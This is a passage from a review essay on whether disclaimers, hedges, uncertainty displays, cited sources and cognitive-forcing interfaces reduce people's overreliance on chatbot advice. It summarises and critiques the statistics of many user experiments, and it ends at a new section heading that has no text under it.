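An earlier experiment in a university course also seemed to favor disclaimers. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for a database assignment. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to double-check it. Students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help.

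The tutor was bad at this question, partly because it tended to agree with whatever a student suggested. Students who saw disclaimers lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, while the others lost 0.14. They also made slightly fewer changes (1.04 against 1.26). Neither difference was statistically significant, although the first came close (p = .06). Students who saw disclaimers wrote significantly longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which might mean they explained their questions more carefully.

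Because the tutor mostly gave poor advice on this question, anything that made students ignore it would have protected their marks. The experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would also have made them ignore good advice. Bo, Kumar and colleagues still recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance, though they note that the effect may wear off. The students asked instead for citations, accuracy figures and material taken from the course, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

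Neither experiment used ChatGPT's actual wording. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. After seeing it, they could change their answers. Only some students saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

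Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. They had little overreliance for the warning to correct, although the paper's title presents the result as a failure of the warning. The students gave the advice about half the average weight found in earlier experiments of this type. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already doubted ChatGPT so much that another warning could add little.

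The result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval includes both a rough halving of the share of changed diagnoses, to about 8%, and a doubling, to about 32%. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a changed diagnosis can't be clearly classed as overreliance or as a good use of advice. The warning had no detectable effect on a skeptical audience, but this is little evidence of how it would affect people who believe most of what a chatbot tells them.

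A warning can also fail because people don't notice it. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) reports a pilot study that made ChatGPT's disclaimer more visible. People took longer to respond and regulated their own thinking more, which the researchers interpret as better monitoring. But slower answers are not necessarily better, as the Estonian students' puzzle results suggested.

### Warnings about a biased medical AI

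*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides more favorable evidence. In its three experiments, participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. Participants first practiced with feedback and had to show that they understood the rule.

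They then classified 60 samples with a recommendation from a simulated AI above each one. The AI was wrong about all ten samples with a 60–40 split in favor of one particular color, and right about the other 50. The researchers then had participants classify 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias and would repeat its mistakes.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment, with 243 people, used the same warning and added a group that received no recommendations.

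The table shows how often participants misclassified samples. The last column covers samples with the opposite 60–40 split, which were about as hard to judge but which the AI classified correctly. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two equally sized subgroups.

| | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
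| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| No information | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| No warning | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| General warning | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| **Experiment 3** | | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| General warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% | 13% |

#### Stating the error rate

In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many errors on the misleading samples as students who weren't told this. The difference was significant only in the second half of the AI phase. By then, the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more, while the informed students had stayed about as cautious as before.

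Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasize a system's errors over its accuracy. But the two messages they tested, "80% correct" and "20% wrong", carry the same information, and the results of the groups that read them did not differ significantly. The "80% correct" group even gave the higher estimate of the AI's error rate, 35% compared with 27%. The true rate was about 17%. The uninformed students came closest, at 22%, although they followed the most wrong advice.

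#### A general warning, tested twice

In the second experiment, the general warning reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%, and also reduced them after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on (32% versus 35%).

Vicente and Matute nonetheless conclude that in the third experiment the warning protected people from the AI's bias after the AI was turned off. They note that the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than the group that had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. This does not show that the warning helped, because the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups, 15% and 24%, did not differ significantly from each other.

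The second and third experiments used the same warning, so it makes sense to pool their results. In a rough pooled estimate that gives more weight to the more precise result, the warning reduced errors on misleading samples by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 16. The warning therefore probably helps somewhat, but people who received it still made far more errors on these samples than the people working without an AI, who got only 4% wrong.

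#### Whether people also rejected right advice

These experiments are more informative than most because they also recorded what happened when the AI was right. In the second experiment, warned and unwarned people made equally few errors on the comparable samples. In the other two, the warned groups' error rates were higher by at most two percentage points. Nearly everyone classified the easier samples correctly. The warning seems to have reduced overreliance without causing much underreliance.

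But the task was unlikely to reveal underreliance. Participants knew the rule and could see the cells, so someone who ignored a correct recommendation would usually reach the same diagnosis alone. The last row of the table shows that the AI helped with one kind of sample, on which unassisted people had a 13% error rate. They hardly needed it on the others. By contrast, a patient who rejects a chatbot's answer about a rash still has no diagnosis.

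### An instruction to be skeptical

Telling people to be skeptical may backfire when their own judgment is less reliable. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments, in a laboratory and online, with 131 participants in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did the task first alone and later with recommendations from a simulated AI. Partway through, the AI temporarily became much less accurate.

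Peters and Scharlau gave people in half of the conditions neutral information before they worked with the AI, and told the others to stay skeptical and review every piece of advice. This is a stronger instruction than a chatbot's disclaimer. The researchers expected it to protect people when the AI got worse, but it did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. The two groups also reported similar levels of trust and distrust. Peters and Scharlau take these results as a reason to doubt that the disclaimers on current chatbots work.

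A warning may mainly send people back to their own judgment, which would explain the contrast with Vicente and Matute's results. People judged the tissue samples very well on their own. In pilot tests of the shapes task, some people never worked out the rule and did little better than guessing, and a second look at a convincing fake photograph may not reveal anything either. Similarly, the Berlin operators could check a diagnosis, but the people judging hotel reviews had no way to check.

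The reasoning questions don't fit this account very well. People answered only about a third of them correctly by themselves, yet the disclaimer seemed to make them more selective. That result may be a fluke. Alternatively, finding a flaw in someone else's argument may be easier than solving the problem alone. If so, the disclaimer's effect would depend on whether people can check the advice, not on whether they could have found the answer themselves.

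### Whether disclaimers make people overconfident

A disclaimer might also increase trust, since disclosing a system's limits may make it seem more honest. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, claims to find this effect. Fifty-two people rated short informational paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The paragraphs about AI carried a warning that they might be inaccurate or incomplete.

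People in Todkar's study generally trusted what they read, rating their trust at an average of 3.9 out of 5. In written comments, some said that the AI disclaimer suggested honesty or self-awareness, and one said that it increased their confidence. These comments show that people can interpret a disclaimer this way, but not how many do. To show that disclaimers create overconfidence, an experiment would have to find that people trust the same text more with a disclaimer than without one, and more than its accuracy justifies. Todkar did not measure whether anyone believed or acted on a false statement.

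Todkar also infers that people had become blind to banners, because those who saw an AI disclaimer in a banner rated its influence on them at 3.11 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.12 from those who saw no disclaimer. But the measure is flawed, because people who saw no disclaimer still gave its influence a moderate rating. Their answers may have reflected their general attitude toward disclaimers, or just a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on these ratings overall.

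### Habituation

It is still plausible that people stop noticing familiar warnings. This would be an example of habituation, the weakening of a response as a stimulus is repeated. Someone who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" for the first time may think about it for a moment, but after seeing it under hundreds of answers, they may no longer notice it. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and for tools that people use only occasionally.

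People may also keep noticing a warning but decide to disregard it, which can be reasonable. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, with a disclaimer under every answer. A user who follows the disclaimer checks an average of 20 answers for each error they find. If a better version makes only 10 errors, they check 100. As the chatbot improves, the same disclaimer gives them less reason to check any particular answer. Whether checking is still worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do, which the disclaimer addresses only with the word "important".

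The experiments in this section were too short to measure habituation to warnings. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in about ten minutes, and the medical students saw only three cases. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before a roughly 15-minute task, so they tested whether people remember a warning rather than whether they tire of seeing it. The warning's effect lasted through the AI phase in their first experiment, but in their third, even warned participants followed more wrong advice in the second half of that phase than in the first.

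Habituation might also explain why ChatGPT's own disclaimer had no visible effect on the medical students, who may have seen it many times before if they used ChatGPT. But their low trust in the chatbot explains the result equally well. To test these explanations, researchers could show the same disclaimer to regular users and newcomers who trust the chatbot equally. They could also follow new users for several months and measure how often they accept right and wrong answers as the disclaimer becomes familiar.

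Designers can make habituation less likely by varying a warning's wording or position, or by making it part of the conversation. This may keep people's attention, but people reminded to check everything still don't know which answers need checking. Bo and colleagues also suggest showing a disclaimer only when error rates are particularly high. People would then see the warning less often, and its presence would indicate a higher risk of error.

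### What makes a warning specific

A warning is specific if it singles out answers that are more likely than others to be wrong. "20% of the recommendations are wrong" is more precise than "AI systems are not infallible", but neither is specific, because both apply equally to every tissue sample. Vicente and Matute could have told participants that the AI misjudged samples with a small majority of light cells. The AI was wrong about all ten of those samples and no others, so anyone who remembered the warning could have ignored the AI on those samples and followed it on the rest.

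Real systems' errors rarely follow such a clear pattern, but a partial pattern is still useful. Suppose that 30 of the chatbot's 50 errors occur in the 100 answers that cite a court case. If a warning appears only on those answers, a user who checks them will find an error in every three or so, on average, instead of one in every 20. The other 900 answers still contain 20 errors, a rate of about 2%, so it is sensible to check them less often but not to assume that they are all correct.

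Such a warning works only if users can recognize the cases it describes. They can easily spot a court citation, but if the warning is about "complex questions", they have to guess which questions are complex for a chatbot. They also need a better option than accepting the answer, such as looking up the case. Finally, they need enough time to apply the warning, and some of the trained drivers on the test track had too little.

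*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review of research relevant to public chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and other organizations, also favors warnings that direct attention to risky content. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it considers. The review distinguishes being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, because a warning can affect one without the others. In an experiment it cites by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements that an AI had generated.

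This distinction is useful, but the review's ranking of interventions rests on few experiments. Only three of the 18 studies it lists tested a general disclaimer or warning. It calculates no average effect and omits Vicente and Matute's experiments, which would have made general warnings look somewhat better. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer's clearest benefit was in behavior, and it did not significantly lower people's ratings of how accurate the advice was. The review nevertheless describes their paper as evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behavior.

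There is even less evidence for specific warnings. The review relies mainly on an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people who read written descriptions of an AI's failure patterns became better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately. The review found no single experiment that compared how closely people checked riskier and safer kinds of content. So researchers don't yet know whether a warning about legal citations, for example, would make users check the citations while still trusting the rest of the AI's output.

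An organization that runs a chatbot can find out where it fails more easily than users can, by comparing its answers with the organization's policies and seeing which topics produce the most errors. The organization may also have a legal reason to do this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that the review discusses, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although correct information was available elsewhere on its website. A general reminder to check important information would have left the customer to find the right page. A warning on answers about topics the chatbot often got wrong, with a link to the official policy, would have shown the customer when and where to check.

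## Chatbots that say they are unsure

Unlike a disclaimer, an expression of doubt (a hedge) in a chatbot's answer can single out that answer for checking. But if a chatbot hedges right answers as often as wrong ones, its hedges are no more useful than a disclaimer for deciding which answers to check.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges that were unrelated to whether the answer was correct. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Most participants saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses. Four of the eight answers were wrong. These participants all first read a disclaimer that AI responses may be inaccurate even when they sound convincing. They could follow links in the answers or search the web themselves.

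One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. A fourth group answered the questions without the AI.

| | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Correct answers |
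|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 3.95 | 64% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 68% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | – | 74% |

The group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the group without hedges on all three measures, while the group with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from it on any. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weaker than the first comparison suggests. The first-person version did make people less willing to depend on the system in the future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.36 for the impersonal version).

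Overall ratings of the system's trustworthiness hardly changed. People who saw first-person hedges rated the system slightly less competent than those who saw no hedges (3.83 against 4.06) and slightly more truthful (3.60 against 3.45). Admitting limits could have both effects, as some of the robot experiments suggested, but the differences are small.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Because every question had only two possible answers, their accuracy figures also give the acceptance rate for each set of questions.

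| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |
| No AI (gave the same answer anyway) | 78% | 35% |

People accepted almost half of the AI's wrong answers even when it prefaced them with "I'm not sure, but...". People without the AI reached the same wrong answers 35% of the time, so not all of this was overreliance. The difference of 13 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the hedged wrong answers misled people. The same estimate for the AI that never hedged is about 32 points.

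People accepted almost as many right answers with first-person hedges as without them. The group that saw these hedges also accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge (56%, compared with 67% in the group that never saw one). This difference may be due to chance, or seeing occasional hedges may have made people warier of everything the AI told them.

### Why random hedges can help

Even random hedges could improve accuracy, probably because participants could also search the web. When an answer had a first-person hedge, they reported using the AI's answer less often (57% of the time instead of 73%) and their own web searches more often (34% instead of 23%).

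Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right and hedges 20 of its answers. The user accepts every unhedged answer. For the hedged ones, the user looks up the correct answer or, if that is impossible, relies on their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time.

| | Uninformative hedges | Informative hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 20 with a hedge | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong answers among the 80 without one | 16 | 5 |
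| Final score if the user looks up hedged answers | 84 | 95 |
| Final score if the user relies on their own judgment | 76 | 87 |

Without hedges, the user would accept everything and score 80. Uninformative hedges raise the score to 84 if the user can look things up, but checking 20 answers picked at random would do the same. If the user can't look things up, uninformative hedges lower the score, because users replace answers that are right 80% of the time with their own judgments, which are right 60% of the time. Informative hedges help in both cases, because the user accepts 75 of the 80 right answers without question but only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, whereas with uninformative hedges the user accepts 80% of each.

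A user who can't look anything up should reject a hedged answer only if they are more likely to be right than the chatbot is when it hedges. The chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't matter for this decision.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) came close to testing this comparison. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI had to find it among 24 similar ones. The person couldn't see which piece the AI had placed. 210 people then read these exchanges and judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. When they saw only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell correct placements from wrong ones.

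The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and an expression of doubt when they knew the placement was wrong. People now accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones. The descriptions account for part of the improvement. In another version, the researchers added doubts based on the model's measured uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. People heeded these doubts but did not make better decisions.

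These were judgments about recordings rather than choices in a live game. Still, they suggest that hedges need to be in the right place, and that even perfectly placed ones leave a good deal of overreliance.

### What the model's confidence reveals

Language models have some information about which of their answers are wrong. A model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how strongly it favors an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations.

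The experiments involved 301 people and three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 of a model's answers, estimating how likely each was to be right. The researchers measured how closely these estimates matched the models' accuracy (calibration) and how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

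The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, because the explanations left out much of the information in the internal probabilities. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

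In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer given with only a statement of certainty. The extra text did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" and then gives three persuasive paragraphs, the explanation may therefore offset some of the warning.

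The wording also had a strong effect in the intended direction. The researchers estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording this way.

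However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even in the matched subset. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could use only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so they rarely had a better answer to switch to.

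### Words, numbers and highlighted text

A chatbot can express uncertainty in words or in numbers. Words fit naturally into a conversation, but people interpret them differently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), research going back more than 50 years shows that people agree fairly well on the meaning of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They are less precise about negative expressions such as "I'm not sure", which could describe an answer with a 30% or a 70% chance of being right.

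A percentage removes this ambiguity, but it may suggest that the model's estimate is more precise than it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were more overconfident on harder questions, so their percentages would be most misleading on the questions where people need the most help.

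Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three uncertainty displays with 192 people. Participants answered medical questions like those Kim and colleagues had used, and the AI was again right about half of them. One display showed a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one showed a score for each reasoning step, and one shaded individual words according to the model's uncertainty.

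None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without any display and between 62% and 65% with one. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67%). In Bo and colleagues' study, by contrast, highlighted words made people accept less advice on reasoning questions. People who saw the overall score accepted 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% among people who saw no display. These last differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the score made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

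People who saw scores for each reasoning step also checked sources less, opening a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without a display. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, whereas Kim and colleagues' hedges had led people to consult other sources. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted a realistic sample, so they did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores. Their results are therefore evidence against typical displays built on an overconfident model, but a display that tracked errors well might do better.

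### How well ordinary hedges track errors

In most conversations, users see whatever hedges a model writes, but no probability. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a crucial detail missing, and two raters recorded whether the models hedged.

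Over both versions, the models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. From these figures, we can work out what a user would have seen in a typical set of 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Without a hedge | 50 | 33 | 83 |

Almost two-thirds of the hedged answers were wrong, so a hedge was worth heeding. But 40% of the answers without a hedge were also wrong, and these made up three-quarters of all the errors. On the measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues used, the hedges scored 0.56, barely above chance. Internal confidence scored around 0.75, but the models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that ordinary wording leaves out much of the available information.

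A user who assumed an answer was safe to trust because the chatbot didn't hedge would be making the same mistake as a nurse who relaxes whenever her robot gives no warning. The danger is greater with incomplete questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" was shortened to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and their error rate rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones.

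The chatbots hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions. Someone who accidentally leaves out a detail will therefore usually get no sign that the chatbot guessed it.

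### Training models to express doubt

Common training methods encourage guessing. In one, developers reward a model only when its answer is right, so a guess has some chance of a reward while "I don't know" has none. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that this kind of training makes calibration worse and hallucinations more frequent.

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes such a method by Damani and colleagues. The model gives an answer and a number for its confidence, and the reward uses a proper scoring rule, so the model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right.

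A simple rule of this type subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 90% confidence loses 0.57 on average, while one that states 30% loses 0.21. The model can still guess, but it scores better if it states low confidence in the guess.

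Other researchers train models in how to word their uncertainty. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) have a model answer the same question repeatedly and use the variation in its answers to decide how much doubt it should express. On factual, mathematical and multiple-choice questions, this training reduced overconfidence and made the model's stated uncertainty better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also trains models to match an uncertainty measure based on repeated answers, after converting that measure into probabilities.

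Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that its answers vary, but it can't expose an error the model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every answer, and this kind of training would then teach the model to sound certain. A further test would be to give the trained models to users, because better model scores don't by themselves show that people accept fewer wrong answers, as the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation illustrates.

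### Sources and contradictions

Some signs of error don't depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

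| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good uncertainty cue should.

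The best format depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In this study, people answered correctly about as often with sources alone (53%) as with sources and an explanation (52%). If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have been correct 74% of the time with the explanation and 69% without it.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations they generated for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory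 explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be due to differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

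## Interfaces that make users think before they accept advice

Someone may know that a system makes mistakes and still accept its advice, because checking takes effort and accepting takes almost none. People who don't open a chatbot's sources, for example, don't necessarily believe that its answer is right. Some designers therefore try to change reliance directly, through cognitive forcing.

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rarely examine each recommendation. They also suspected that people might take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

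### Three ways to interrupt

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing an ingredient that contained little.

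Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

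Another group worked without the AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different version of the interface in each block. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
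| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, although people still did much worse on the misleading questions than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the choice of replacement, the fall in overreliance (from 30% to 26%) was not significant.

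They did not report how often people accepted right advice. The last row is an estimate based on the other figures and on the AI being wrong on 3 of the 12 questions in each block. When the AI was right, accepting its advice meant answering correctly. By this estimate, forcing cut acceptance of right advice by about 5 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 16, so the drop was fairly selective. But the total score hardly changed. With forcing, people got about 0.57 more answers right per block where the AI was wrong and about 0.45 fewer where it was right. Many who rejected a wrong suggestion picked another wrong ingredient, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

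### What users thought of the designs

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.91 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing designs, and their wish to use the system often at 3.78 with ordinary explanations and 3.62 with forcing designs, but neither difference was significant. People did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

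The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the questions where it was wrong. This could happen with any design, because someone who catches an AI's mistakes has reason to trust and like it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thought, and split participants at the median. Among those above the median, forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions followed from 77% to 57%. Among those below it, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and others.

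This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Both groups improved at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group). The groups differed more clearly only when the replacement counted too. The researchers also analyzed the groups separately, and a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ.

When the interface made them think first, people who enjoy thinking reported less trust in the system (down from 3.89 to 3.56) and less wish to use it (down from 3.75 to 3.44). Ratings from people who enjoy thinking less did not change significantly. Those who enjoy thinking may have felt they didn't need the interruption, but with ordinary explanations they had followed more than three-quarters of the wrong suggestions.

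### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In this account, people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of doing a task themselves or checking the AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right.

Suppose advice is wrong with probability *p*, an error loses the user *L*, and checking takes effort worth *c* and always corrects an error. Checking is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*. In one of Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies, the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time and people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. On average, checking an answer would earn them about 0.2 cents more in the first case and 10 cents more in the second.

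A warning can change only a person's estimate of *p*. If it doubles the estimate from 10% to 20%, the expected gain from checking a one-cent answer rises from 0.1 to 0.2 cents, which will persuade hardly anyone to check. Cognitive forcing changes the effort involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it makes relying on the AI take more effort. It can also make checking easier, since people who have to wait can use the time to think, and people who have already decided can compare their answer with the AI's.

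The account predicts that people will rely less on wrong advice when more is at stake and when explanations are easier to check. It also predicts that explanations will help most on hard tasks, where checking an explanation saves the most work compared with solving the problem alone.

#### Testing the account with mazes

To test these predictions, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and in some versions it also highlighted the path to it. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path passed through a wall.

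The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, as the researchers expected, but reduced it in the largest. Written directions ("left, up, right...") were harder to check and did not reduce overreliance. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Higher pay also reduced overreliance.

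Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting would reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, but it had no clear effect. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but if researchers judge how much effort a task takes only after seeing the results, they can explain almost any result this way. Their fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations by offering them more pay to do without. People gave up more pay for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, so they found it more useful there, even though it had not clearly reduced overreliance.

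The studies did not separately report how often people accepted correct advice, but highlighting also increased the share of correct final answers on the largest mazes. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, people could not have achieved this just by rejecting more of its advice.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. A chatbot's error is rarely so easy to see from its explanation, and in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Making people do part of the work can also backfire. When Bo and colleagues left the answer out of a chatbot's advice, people used less of the correct advice on the jar task.

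### Tests with language models

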